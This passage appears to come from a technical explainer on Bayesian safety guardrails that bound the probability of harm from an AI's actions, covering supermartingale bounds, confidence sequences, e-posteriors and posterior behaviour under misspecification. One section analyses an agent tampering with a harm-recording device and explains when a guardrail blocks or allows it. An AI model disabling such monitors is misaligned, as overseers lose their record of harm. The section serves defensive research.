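Without independence the truth need not win, but it is unlikely to lose very much of its weight. The proof looks at the inverse of that weight after $t$ observations, $W_t = 1/P(h^* \mid D_t)$, which grows as the truth becomes less plausible. Write $h(z \mid D_t)$ for the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to $z$ as the next observation. When $h^*$ generates the data, Bayes' rule gives

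$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = \sum_z h^*(z \mid D_t)\, \frac{\sum_h P(h \mid D_t)\, h(z \mid D_t)}{P(h^* \mid D_t)\, h^*(z \mid D_t)} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{P(h^* \mid D_t)} = W_t$$

where the outer sum covers the observations that $h^*$ considers possible. The factor $h^*(z \mid D_t)$ cancels. What remains on top is the posterior-average prediction for $z$, and these predictions add up to at most 1. So $W_t$ never rises on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

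For instance, suppose the truth is a fair coin, its only rival gives heads a probability of 0.9, and each has a weight of one half, so $W_t = 2$. Heads lowers the truth's weight to 0.357 and raises $W$ to 2.8, while tails raises the weight to 0.833 and lowers $W$ to 1.2. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average of $W$ is still 2.

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high a non-negative supermartingale can climb:

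$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t W_t \geq \lambda\Big) \leq \frac{W_0}{\lambda}$$

Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. Suppose an investor buys at $W_0$ and plans to sell as soon as the price reaches $\lambda$. If the price never rises on average, the plan can't return more than $W_0$ on average. The plan returns at least $\lambda$ whenever the price reaches $\lambda$, so the probability of reaching $\lambda$, times $\lambda$, is at most $W_0$.

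Here $W_0 = 1/P(h^*)$. Setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(h^*))$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. The decision-maker can therefore consult the posterior after every observation without weakening the guarantee.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) had already used the same supermartingale to show that the truth's weight stays above some positive constant with probability one. Ville's inequality gives a value for the constant, but the bound can then fail with probability at most $\delta$.

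A small example shows that nobody can improve much on that value in general. Suppose the true hypothesis assigns probability $\delta$ to the first observation being 1, and its only rival assigns it probability 1. Let the true hypothesis have a prior of 0.01 and let $\delta$ be 0.05. With probability 0.05 the first observation is 1, and the true hypothesis's weight falls to about 0.000505, just above the limit of 0.0005. The weight never changes after that, because both hypotheses treat every later observation as a fair coin toss.

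### Two bounds on the probability of harm

The true harm probability times the truth's weight is one of the products that the product rule compares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Dividing by the truth's weight, which is at least $\delta P(h^*)$ with probability $1 - \delta$, gives what Bengio and colleagues call the weak bound:

$$q_{h^*}(a) \;\leq\; \frac{\max_h P(h \mid D)\, q_h(a)}{\delta\, P(h^*)}$$

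The plausible-set rule has a bound of its own. Choose $\alpha$ below $\delta P(h^*)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the truth's weight is then above $\alpha$ at all times. The rule keeps every hypothesis with a weight of at least $\alpha$, since the combined weight to which it compares each hypothesis is never more than 1. The truth is therefore in the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. (A plain cut-off at $\alpha$ would be enough for this proof. The ranked version may keep more hypotheses, and it always keeps at least the leader.)

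For A, B and C, with equal priors of one third, the largest product is B's 0.024. With $\delta = 0.1$, the weak bound is $0.024/0.0333$, or 0.72. The plausible-set rule needs $\alpha$ just under 0.033, which keeps A and B in the set and gives a bound of 0.30. With $\delta = 0.01$, the weak bound is 7.2, which is above 1 and so doesn't constrain a probability. The plausible set now includes C, and the plausible-set bound is 0.90.

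If C is true, both of the bounds at $\delta = 0.1$ are too low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because C's weight of 0.02 is less than a tenth of its prior, and when C is true, the probability of data this misleading is at most 0.1. The guarantee limits how often the method fails over all the data that the truth might produce, not the chance that the bound is wrong for the data in hand. The decision-maker can't tell from the data in hand whether they are misleading.

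The product rule acts on the selected hypothesis's own harm probability, which neither theorem covers. With dependent data, that probability can stay too low forever. In the example with the misleading first observation, suppose the truth gives an action a harm probability of 0.90 and the rival gives it 0.01. The products are about 0.0005 and 0.01, so the rule selects the rival every time. A plausible set with $\alpha = 0.0004$ would keep the truth and give a harm probability of 0.90. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend the plausible set for safety, though they warn that it is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

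### The price of a broad class

Both bounds contain $P(h^*)$, the prior of the true hypothesis, which the decision-maker can't identify. When there are $n$ hypotheses with equal priors, $P(h^*)$ is $1/n$. The paper's simulation has 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so the theorem gives a guarantee only when $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. In other classes, the decision-maker has to assume a lower limit on $P(h^*)$.

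That limit may be tiny. Suppose the hypotheses are computer programs, each extra bit of length halves the prior, and the true program has a prior of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\alpha$ must be below $8 \times 10^{-32}$. The weak bound is then useless unless every product is smaller still. The plausible set remains finite, but if its leading member has a weight of 0.90, the general limit allows it up to about $10^{30}$ hypotheses.

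Data alone will not reliably shrink such a set to a useful size. Suppose that after long experience the true program holds nearly all the weight. A copy of it with one added clause, under which a particular untried action ends in disaster, fits the data exactly as well and will continue to do so until somebody tries the action. The copy has less weight only because it is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight. It stays in the set as long as the clause takes no more than about 103 bits, or roughly a dozen characters of ordinary text. Many harmless actions would probably have a copy of this kind.

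The theorem applies only if the class contains the truth, but a class broad enough to do so tends to make the bound high. The guarantee is most informative for a small class whose hypotheses have substantial priors, which is also where it is hardest to be confident that one of them is true.

### Confidence sequences

There is a way to avoid guessing the truth's prior. Ville's inequality shows that the truth keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of *its own* prior, so the decision-maker can apply that test to each hypothesis separately and keep $h$ if

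$$\frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(h)} > \delta$$

The truth passes at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whatever its prior was.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses this construction to build a *confidence sequence*, a series of sets, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with at least a stated probability. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only for a single sample size, so an analyst who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will be wrong too often. A confidence sequence lets the analyst stop at any time and for any reason. In one example, someone drew balls without replacement from an urn of 650 green and 350 red ones. After 61 balls, the 95 per cent sets for the two totals no longer overlapped, so the person could stop and conclude that most of the balls were green.

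Here the prior need not express anyone's beliefs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that a prior concentrated near the truth gives the narrowest sets, while one that puts almost no probability there gives wider sets with the same guarantee. They recommend a uniform prior for people who don't know where the truth lies.

In the example, the ratios of posterior to prior are 2.7 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.06 for C. With $\delta = 0.1$, the test keeps A and B, and the worst case is 0.30. With $\delta = 0.05$, it also keeps C, and the worst case is 0.90. Splitting a hypothesis into copies doesn't change the ratio, because each copy's prior and posterior shrink by the same factor. Changing the scale of a continuous parameter doesn't change it either, because the conversion factor cancels.

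The ratio also equals the likelihood of $h$ divided by the average likelihood over the prior. The test therefore closely resembles the cut-off of Epstein and Schneider, who compare each theory with the best-fitting one. Their test is stricter at the same cut-off because the highest likelihood is never below the average, and at 0.05 it excludes C.

The ratio test is also too cautious when the class is broad. The fixed $\alpha$ discards copies of the true program that have long extra clauses, but the ratio test keeps every copy, however long and contrived its clause, because the copy's ratio always equals the truth's.

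### Evidence multiplied by loss

A rule related to the product rule has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the truth's prior. *The E-Posterior* (Grünwald, 2023) starts from *e-variables*. An e-variable for hypothesis $h$ is a non-negative function $S_h$ of the data whose average is at most 1 if $h$ is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against $h$, at odds that don't favour the bettor if $h$ is true, so a large payout is evidence against $h$. The prior of $h$ divided by its posterior is one example of an e-variable.

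Grünwald's e-posterior is the inverse, $1/S_h$, and he bounds the risk of a decision $d$ by

$$\bar R(d) = \max_h \frac{1}{S_h}\, L(h, d)$$

where $L(h, d)$ is the loss from $d$ if $h$ is true. The recommended decision is the one with the smallest $\bar R$. With prior divided by posterior as the e-variable, the e-posterior values in the example are 2.7, 0.24 and 0.06. If the loss from allowing the action is its harm probability, the three products are 0.027, 0.072 and 0.054, so $\bar R$ is 0.072.

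With this e-variable, Grünwald's rule always chooses the same decision as Cattaneo's plausibility-weighted criterion. The e-posterior is the likelihood divided by its prior-weighted average. That average is the same for every hypothesis, so dividing by it doesn't change which decision has the smallest maximum product of loss and likelihood. Grünwald's analysis therefore adds a guarantee but doesn't make the decisions more cautious.

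The guarantee is that, if $h^*$ is true,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(h^*, d)}{\bar R(d)}\right] \leq 1$$

even when the decision depends on the data. The proof takes one step. Since $\bar R$ is the largest of the products, it is at least $L(h^*, d)/S_{h^*}$. The ratio in the brackets is therefore at most $S_{h^*}$, which has an average of at most 1.

Only the average ratio of the real harm probability to the estimate, over all the data sets that might have arisen, has to stay below 1. The harm probability can therefore exceed 0.072, and if B is true it is more than four times as high. Dividing 0.072 by $\delta$ gives a ceiling that holds with probability $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ the ceiling is 0.72, which matches the weak bound because the priors are equal. With unequal priors, Grünwald's version uses each hypothesis's own prior, while the weak bound requires the prior of the true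 hypothesis.

A guarantee that holds on average is useful when the stakes depend on the results. In Grünwald's illustration, a trial tests whether a vaccine's efficacy is at most 30 per cent or at least 50 per cent, and officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if it passes. The evidence is stronger than they had hoped, and the virus may be spreading faster, so they consider vaccinating all adults. Doing so would multiply the possible losses by some factor. If a risk checker has set a limit in advance, and the officials always keep the factor times $\bar R$ below it, the expected loss also stays below the limit. The checker doesn't need to know how the officials chose the factor.

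A standard posterior can fail badly even when the model is correct. Grünwald gives an example of estimating a mean in which both the importance of the problem and when sampling stops depend on the data. The expected loss under the posterior is 1, but the actual average loss can be arbitrarily large.

If the prior is bad, Grünwald writes, "the bounds get loose rather than wrong". If someone had put 0.998 of the prior on C, which fits the data worst, and 0.001 on each of the others, the bound for allowing the action would rise from 0.072 to about 1.15. A bound above 1 is useless as a limit on a probability, but the guarantee still holds. Grünwald assumes in this paper that the model is correct, so the guarantee protects against a badly chosen prior but not against a class that lacks the truth.

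### Evidence against a level of harm

Grünwald's bound of 0.72 is well above the 0.30 from the confidence sequence, although both use the same evidence and the same $\delta$. *The E-measure* (Koning, 2026) explains the gap. An E-measure measures the evidence against whole claims, such as "the harm probability is at least 0.30", as well as against single hypotheses. Its defining axiom is that the evidence against a claim equals the least evidence against any hypothesis that would make the claim true, because refuting the claim requires refuting all of those hypotheses.

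In the example, dividing the prior by the posterior gives evidence of 0.37 against A, 4.2 against B and 16.7 against C. B and C both imply a harm probability of at least 0.30, so the evidence against that claim is the smaller of their two values, 4.2. Only C implies a harm probability of at least 0.90, so the evidence against that claim is 16.7.

These numbers lead to an upper bound on the harm probability of every action at once. For each action, the decision-maker can take the highest harm probability against which the evidence is still below $1/\delta$. The true hypothesis $h^*$ implies that each action's harm probability is at least its true value, so the evidence against that claim is no greater than the evidence against $h^*$. The evidence against $h^*$ averages at most 1, so the probability that it reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. All the bounds therefore hold together with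 probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ the evidence must be below 10, and the bound is 0.30. With $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is 0.90.

Koning shows that Grünwald's bound follows from this one through a version of Markov's inequality, which uses only a quantity's average to limit how often it can be large. That step loses information and accounts for the difference between 0.30 and 0.72. The weak bound and the plausible-set bound of Bengio and colleagues differ by the same amount in the example, for much the same reason. In each pair, one bound is a maximum of products and the other is a worst case over the hypotheses that survive a test.

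Koning's bound also avoids the problem caused by adding a constant to every loss, because it depends only on how the consequences rank from better to worse. Adding 0.02 to every loss raises the bound by exactly 0.02. The consequences needn't be numbers, so a decision-maker who can rank injuries without assigning them numbers could use the same method.

The decision-maker also has some freedom in choosing $\delta$. In the example, someone who wants to approve the action has a motive to choose $\delta = 0.1$ after noticing that 0.05 would include C. The usual guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is fixed in advance. Koning proves a weaker guarantee for $\delta$ chosen after seeing the data: the probability of error given the chosen $\delta$, divided by that $\delta$, is at most 1 on average. The decision-maker can then combine evidence from further studies by multiplication. If new data provide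 evidence of 3 against B, the combined evidence is 12.5, which is enough to exclude B at $\delta = 0.1$.

### Harm that occurred and harm that a device recorded

In Bengio and colleagues' recording-device example, the true hypothesis is about harm that has occurred, and its rival is about harm that the device has recorded. No data can distinguish the two while the device works. The theorem for independent data doesn't apply to such a pair because it requires hypotheses that give different distributions over observations.

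Suppose the rival hypothesis has a prior of 0.99, the true one has a prior of 0.01, and someone proposes to disable the device. Under the true hypothesis, tampering is harmful, and this action has a harm probability of 0.95. Under the rival hypothesis, the record will be clean, and the harm probability is 0.02. The prior times the harm probability is 0.0095 for the true hypothesis and 0.0198 for the rival, so the product rule selects the rival and allows the action. No amount of correctly recorded data would change this.

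The plausible-set rule does better if $\alpha$ is small enough. With $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem requires $\alpha$ below 0.001. The true hypothesis, which has weight 0.01, then stays in the set, so the worst case is 0.95 and the decision-maker refuses. In general, the probability that either hypothesis ever drops out while the device works approaches zero as $\alpha$ does. Such a guardrail could therefore block the first attempt at tampering whenever it comes, provided that the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

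The rule has to block the first attempt at tampering, because its protection may end if the device fails. Suppose the device breaks, harm occurs and the record stays clean. If a clean record had probability 0.01 under the truth and 0.99 under the rival, this observation cuts the truth's weight from 0.01 to about 0.0001. With $\alpha = 0.0009$, the truth is no longer in the set, and the rule would approve the next attempt based on the rival's estimate of 0.02.

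## What a posterior does when every hypothesis is false

The guarantees described so far protect a true hypothesis. If the class contains none, then in simple cases nearly all the posterior weight ends up, as data accumulate, on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. But this result depends on conditions that many classes don't meet, and even where it holds, the posterior can be far too confident.

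### The drift towards the closest hypothesis

For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and independent observations $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{h_1(z_i)}{h_2(z_i)}$$

Each observation adds one term to the sum. When $p^*$ generates the observations, the average size of a term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\log \frac{h_1(z)}{h_2(z)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, h_2) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, h_1)$$

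By the law of large numbers, the sum grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so the odds grow exponentially in favour of whichever hypothesis is closer to the true distribution $p^*$, whether or not $p^*$ is in the class.

In the earlier example of a fair coin and two hypotheses that give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.9, the log odds shift toward 0.6 by an average of 0.49 nats per toss. With equal priors, the expected log odds after 20 tosses correspond to about 18,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6, even though that hypothesis is also false.

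This argument is nearly a complete proof for a finite class. It requires independent observations from one fixed distribution and a single closest hypothesis with positive prior probability and finite divergence. Jewson's (2026) review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces the general result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk.

Infinite classes need more. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates around the closest hypothesis $\tilde h$ under these conditions:

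- The observations are independent draws from $p^*$, and $\tilde h$ has a finite divergence from it.
- The ratio $h(z)/\tilde h(z)$ has a finite average under $p^*$ for every $h$ in the class.
- The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of $\tilde h$, where a neighbourhood consists of hypotheses that predict almost as well as $\tilde h$ does.
- The class is not too complex. It must be possible to sort the hypotheses at any given distance from $\tilde h$ into a limited number of groups, such that the data can separate $\tilde h$ from every member of a group and from every mixture of its members.

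The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a mixture of hypotheses may lie outside the class and fit the data better than any member. When the class contains the truth, the posterior often needs little more than sufficient prior probability near the truth to concentrate there. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the class doesn't contain the truth and putting prior probability near the closest hypothesis is not sufficient.

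The theorem can be reassuring where it applies. Kleijn and van der Vaart use it to show that an analyst who wants to learn a regression curve, and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors, can still recover the correct curve even though the winning hypothesis is false about the errors.

### Two coins that are equally wrong

Suppose the coin is fair and the only hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75. Each head raises the log odds in favour of 0.75 by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and each tail lowers them by the same amount. With equal priors, the log odds after $n$ tosses are therefore $\ln 3$ times the excess of heads over tails. This is a random walk, and it has no drift because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth.

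After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the difference between heads and tails is 10. A difference of 10 gives odds of $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. Odds at least this lopsided occur in about 37 per cent of such experiments, favouring each hypothesis equally often, and the odds are level in only 8 per cent. More data makes the overconfidence worse, because the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is 100, and the odds are $3^{100}$ to 1. If the difference later changes sign, the posterior will favour the other hypothesis and can become just as confident in it.

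Kleijn and van der Vaart extend their theorem to classes with several equally close hypotheses. The extension shows that the posterior's weight ends up near the set of closest hypotheses, but not how the weight is divided among them. They consider exact ties somewhat artificial, and near-ties are probably the greater concern in practice.

If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, 0.75 is the closer hypothesis, but after 50 tosses there is still about a 6 per cent chance that 0.25 has the larger weight. If 0.75 were exactly right, that chance would be about 4 in 100,000. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, make the same comparison with slightly different coins. The posterior eventually concentrates on the better hypothesis, but it needs many more observations than if that hypothesis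 were true. Grünwald and van Ommen also mention a conjecture by Ziheng Yang that ties of this kind explain why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

This is dangerous for a cautious decision-maker. If the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.25 is the one that implies harm, 55 heads in 100 tosses reduce its weight to about 0.00002, although it describes the coin exactly as well as its rival does.

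### Intervals that miss too often

Such ties usually don't arise with a continuous parameter, but the posterior can still be narrower or wider than the data justify. In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, the posterior is approximately normal after many observations. If the model is correct, the posterior's spread matches the variability of the best-fitting estimate across repeated samples. A 95 per cent *credible interval*, which holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability, then also works as a confidence interval, containing the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples.

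If the model is misspecified, the posterior centres on the parameter value of the closest hypothesis. Jewson attributes this result to Chernozhukov and Hong (2003) and to a later paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). The estimate centres on the same value, but the two spreads no longer agree:

$$\text{posterior: } \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \qquad\qquad \text{estimate: } \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

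Here $H$ measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves around its peak, and $J$ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. When the model is correct, $H$ and $J$ are equal, so the expressions agree. Statisticians call the right-hand expression the *sandwich covariance* because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$.

Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from 100 measurements and assumes each has a standard deviation of 1, when the real value is 3. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 95 per cent credible interval extends 0.196 on either side of the sample mean. But the sample mean itself varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the interval contains the real mean only about 49 per cent of the time. With 10,000 measurements, both standard deviations would be ten times smaller, and the interval would still contain the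 real mean only about 49 per cent of the time. If the real standard deviation of each measurement were 0.5 instead, the interval would be wider than necessary and would almost always contain the real mean.

In this example, the closest hypothesis has the right mean, and the posterior converges to it. Only the posterior's uncertainty is wrong. A rule that picks the most pessimistic value with reasonable posterior support would therefore choose from too narrow a range.

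### A lucky hypothesis in a large class

If the class is large enough, the posterior may never settle near the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford prove this for binary classification in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

Each example has an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and each classifier in the class reports one feature as its guess. One good classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently on each example. All the others are wrong 30 per cent of the time, but only on the hard examples, which make up 60 per cent of the total. On each hard example, each of these classifiers has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On the remaining 40 per cent, the easy examples, they are all correct.

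To apply Bayes' rule, the learner has to turn classifiers into hypotheses that assign probabilities. Grünwald and Langford use a standard conversion, which assumes that a classifier errs with the same probability whatever the features are. This makes the class misspecified, because the other features carry information about the label that the conversion ignores. The closest hypothesis is still the good classifier with an error probability of 0.20.

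After $m$ examples, about $0.6m$ have been hard. Any particular bad classifier has a probability of about $2^{-0.6m}$ of having guessed all of them correctly, so one of the first $2^{0.6m}$ or so bad classifiers will probably have made no mistakes. The proof uses a prior that falls only slowly along the list, roughly as $1/k$ for the $k$-th classifier. This lucky classifier's low prior therefore reduces its posterior odds by about $0.6m$ bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. The good classifier has made mistakes on 20 per cent of the examples, which reduces its likelihood by about $0.72m$ bits. The posterior odds therefore favour the lucky classifier by about 0.12 bits per example, or roughly 4,000 to 1 after 100 examples, ignoring smaller terms.

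The lucky classifier soon fails on new hard examples, but by then another classifier further down the list fits all the data so far. The posterior keeps moving from one bad classifier to the next, and its predictions remain wrong about 30 per cent of the time however much data arrives.

If the best classifier has error rate $\mu$, the construction can make the posterior's predictions err at any rate between $\mu$ and $H(\mu)/2$, where $H(\mu) = -\mu\log_2\mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$. The largest gap is about 16 percentage points, which occurs when the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time and the posterior's predictions err 36 per cent of the time. The ratio between the two rates can be larger when errors are rare. If the best error rate is 1 per cent, the posterior's can stay at about 4 per cent. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the long-run frequency of errors cannot exceed $H(\mu)$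 in any problem of this type. For a best error rate of 1 per cent, that limit is about 8 per cent.

Bayes' rule goes wrong because it treats a perfect record as much stronger evidence than it is, given how the mistakes arise. The good classifier's low prior isn't the cause, since the proof still works if that prior is 0.99. If one of the hypotheses were true, any positive prior would be enough for the posterior to concentrate on it. The problem is also learnable. A simple method that adds a penalty for a low prior to each classifier's observed error rate, and picks the classifier with the lowest total, converges to the best error rate.

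The construction is artificial, and Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians have mostly applied this conversion to classifiers with graded outputs, not to ones that output only 0 or 1. A prior that falls faster along the list also shrinks the gap, but any prior that falls as a power of $k$ still leaves some gap when the best error rate is low enough.

### Regression with points that are too easy

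Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, the published version of their 2014 report, look for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most widely used statistical models. The analyst predicts a quantity $Y$ from up to 50 variables, of which only four matter:

$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \text{noise}$$

Each hypothesis specifies how many variables to include, their coefficients, and a noise variance that is the same for all observations. In the correctly specified version of the experiment, the noise variance is constant at 1/40. In the misspecified version, each observation is, by coin toss, either ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or easy, with every variable and $Y$ exactly zero, so the average noise variance is again 1/40. The closest hypothesis has the right four coefficients and a variance of 1/40,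 and no other hypothesis in the class has a smaller expected squared error.

The easy points are the opposite of outliers, since they lie exactly on the line the analyst hopes to find, but they still badly distort the posterior. In the 2014 report, which averages results over 30 runs, the posterior puts most of its weight on models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 observations, its squared prediction error is about three times that of the closest hypothesis. It is also overconfident, because it implies smaller errors than it makes. The same method does very well on the correctly specified data.

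When the model class is misspecified, raising the limit from 50 variables to 100 makes the posterior take much longer to recover, though it makes almost no difference when the class is correctly specified. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables the misspecified posterior might never recover, but they stress that experiments with finite samples can't prove this.

They call their own data "evilly chosen", and the problems are smaller if the easy points vary a little instead of being exactly zero. One commonly recommended prior works well until the proportion of easy points rises. Other standard ways to choose a model, including cross-validation, also have severe problems with these data, so the difficulty isn't limited to Bayesian methods. The published version cites later work on several real data sets in which lowering the learning rate, an exponent on the likelihood,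 substantially improved the predictions. Noise that varies from one region to another is common in real data, so the experiment seems a good reason to be wary of large regression models, though it doesn't measure how often they fail.

### When an average is closer than any hypothesis

Large classes fail in this way even though the posterior's averaged predictions come with a strong guarantee. The probability that the whole class gives to the data, $P(D)$, is a sum over hypotheses, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. So for the closest hypothesis $\tilde h$ in a countable class,

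$$-\log P(D) \;\leq\; -\log \tilde h(D) + \log \frac{1}{P(\tilde h)}$$

The left side is the total log-loss from predicting each observation in turn with the posterior average. If $\tilde h$ has a prior of 0.01, this total is at most 4.6 nats higher than the total log-loss of $\tilde h$, however many observations there are and whatever process generates them. Grünwald and van Ommen credit a more general version of this bound to Andrew Barron.

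The bound does not guarantee that the posterior will soon concentrate near $\tilde h$, because it also holds if the weight lies on hypotheses that are individually much worse than $\tilde h$, provided that their average predicts at least as well. This can happen only if some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis is. For example, each of the two biased coins is 0.144 nats from a fair coin, but an equal mixture of their predictions gives heads its true probability of 0.5.

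A class that contains all mixtures of its members is *convex*. In a convex class no mixture can be closer to the truth than the closest hypothesis, so Grünwald and van Ommen call this kind of misspecification benign. The linear regression class is not convex. Each hypothesis in it has constant noise variance, but a mixture of many regression lines can have a small variance where the lines meet and a larger one where they spread apart. At the easy points, where all the variables are zero, the lines nearly coincide. The averaged prediction has a much smaller variance there than $\tilde h$, and it gains more log-likelihood at these points than it loses at the others. Bayes' rule therefore gives more weight to complicated models because they help imitate uneven noise, although each of them predicts $Y$ badly.

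Enlarging the class to include all the mixtures would restore convergence, but this is often impractical. In the regression example, the analyst would have to allow mixtures of arbitrarily many normal distributions. Grünwald and Langford also note that in classification, the closest mixture may make more errors than the best single classifier.

When the averaged prediction beats the best single hypothesis by a wide margin, Grünwald and van Ommen call it *hypercompression*, because a better log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. Hypercompression can be a sign that every hypothesis is false. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the averaged prediction would beat that hypothesis by $K$ nats or more with probability at most $e^{-K}$. In one run of their experiment, the lead exceeded 30 nats at about 90 observations, which should happen less than once in ten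 trillion times. The rules for choosing a cautious hypothesis use the weights and harm probabilities of single hypotheses, so good predictions from the average are no evidence that the rules have good hypotheses to choose from.

### What the weight of a false hypothesis measures

If everyone agrees that a hypothesis is false, its weight cannot be the probability that it is true. The weight could instead be the probability that the hypothesis is the closest to the truth in its class, which is in line with how Ghirri and colleagues interpret prior weights. Grünwald and Langford similarly describe a prior over classifiers as the probability that each is the best one for the problem. The statistician Stephen Walker and the philosopher Olav Vassend have explored the idea in more depth. This interpretation fits the convergence theorems well, since the weight of the closest hypothesis tends to 1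 when their conditions hold.

With limited data, however, Bayes' rule gives the wrong probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is *true*, but the calculation needs the probability of the data if the hypothesis is *closest*. Suppose someone knows that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.51 or 0.49, with equal probability, and wants to know whether 0.75 or 0.25 is closer to it. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the correct probability that 0.75 is closer is about 0.60, but the posterior over the two false hypotheses gives 0.99998. Getting the right answer required considering 0.51 and 0.49, a class that contains the truth, and someone who had such a class would not need the false hypotheses.

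Which hypothesis is closest also depends on the measure of distance. Jewson points out that the log-loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so slightly changing a model's tails, or removing one outlier, can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a hypothesis is exact except that it gives a probability of one in a billion to an event that happens 1 per cent of the time. It loses about 0.15 nats per observation, so a rival that is mediocre throughout and loses 0.10 is closer by this measure. Someone who fears rare disasters might welcome this penalty, but a different measure could suit other purposes.

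A second interpretation treats the posterior as a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. Jewson considers the version by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) the clearest account of Bayesian analysis with a misspecified model. They define the posterior as the distribution $q$ over hypotheses that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\big[-\log P(D \mid h)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P)$$

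where $P$ is the prior. The first term is the average misfit to the data and the second is the distance from the prior. A little algebra shows that the sum equals the divergence of $q$ from the ordinary posterior, plus a constant, so the ordinary posterior is the minimum. This derivation nowhere assumes that a hypothesis is true. The choice of KL divergence has a justification too, since it ensures that processing the data in two batches gives the same result as processing them all at once.

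This account explains why someone might use Bayes' rule with false hypotheses, but it doesn't turn the weights into probabilities of anything. It also doesn't settle how much the fit should count. If the misfit term counted half as much, C's weight in the three-hypothesis example would rise from 0.02 to about 0.10, so whether C passes a cut-off such as $\alpha = 0.05$ depends on the choice of scale. Jewson warns that the formula by itself doesn't guarantee a meaningful statement of uncertainty. A hypothesis's weight reflects how well it has predicted the data so far relative to the others, adjusted for its prior. A higher weight may be a good reason to take one hypothesis more seriously than another, but it doesn't imply that any of them is reliable.

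Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that analysts should treat a Bayesian model as a working tool, fitting it, checking it against the data, and replacing it when it fails. The posterior describes what follows from the model's assumptions, and analysts need a separate comparison with the data to see whether those assumptions are good enough. In the coin example, if heads had a probability of 0.75, the chance of 55 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would be about 1 in 90,000, so an analyst who checked would reject the hypothesis that the posterior had given nearly all the weight.

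The check doesn't supply a replacement, though, and a decision may be due before anyone finds one. It also can't test the harm probabilities of actions that nobody has tried.

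## How the guarantee fails when the truth is outside the class

When every hypothesis is false, the posterior in simple cases drifts towards the one closest to the truth. Bengio and colleagues remark that if the class doesn't contain the truth, the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence can replace it in their convergence theorem for independent observations. Their remark concerns posterior weights. Making the same substitution in the harm bound only limits the probability of harm according to the closest hypothesis, and the true probability can be far higher.

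### What the bound covers

Let $h^\circ$ be the closest hypothesis, and suppose for now that there is only one. Let $\tilde h$ be the hypothesis that the product rule selects for action $a$, and let $q^*(a)$ be the true harm probability, which no longer belongs to any hypothesis in the class. Once $h^\circ$ has the largest weight, the inequalities from the original proof still hold:

$$P(h^\circ \mid D)\, q_{\tilde h}(a) \;\geq\; P(\tilde h \mid D)\, q_{\tilde h}(a) \;\geq\; P(h^\circ \mid D)\, q_{h^\circ}(a)$$

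Dividing by the weight of $h^\circ$ gives $q_{\tilde h}(a) \geq q_{h^\circ}(a)$. The original proof could stop there, because the hypothesis on the right was the true one. Now all that follows is

$$q^*(a) \;\leq\; q_{\tilde h}(a) + \big[\, q^*(a) - q_{h^\circ}(a) \,\big]$$

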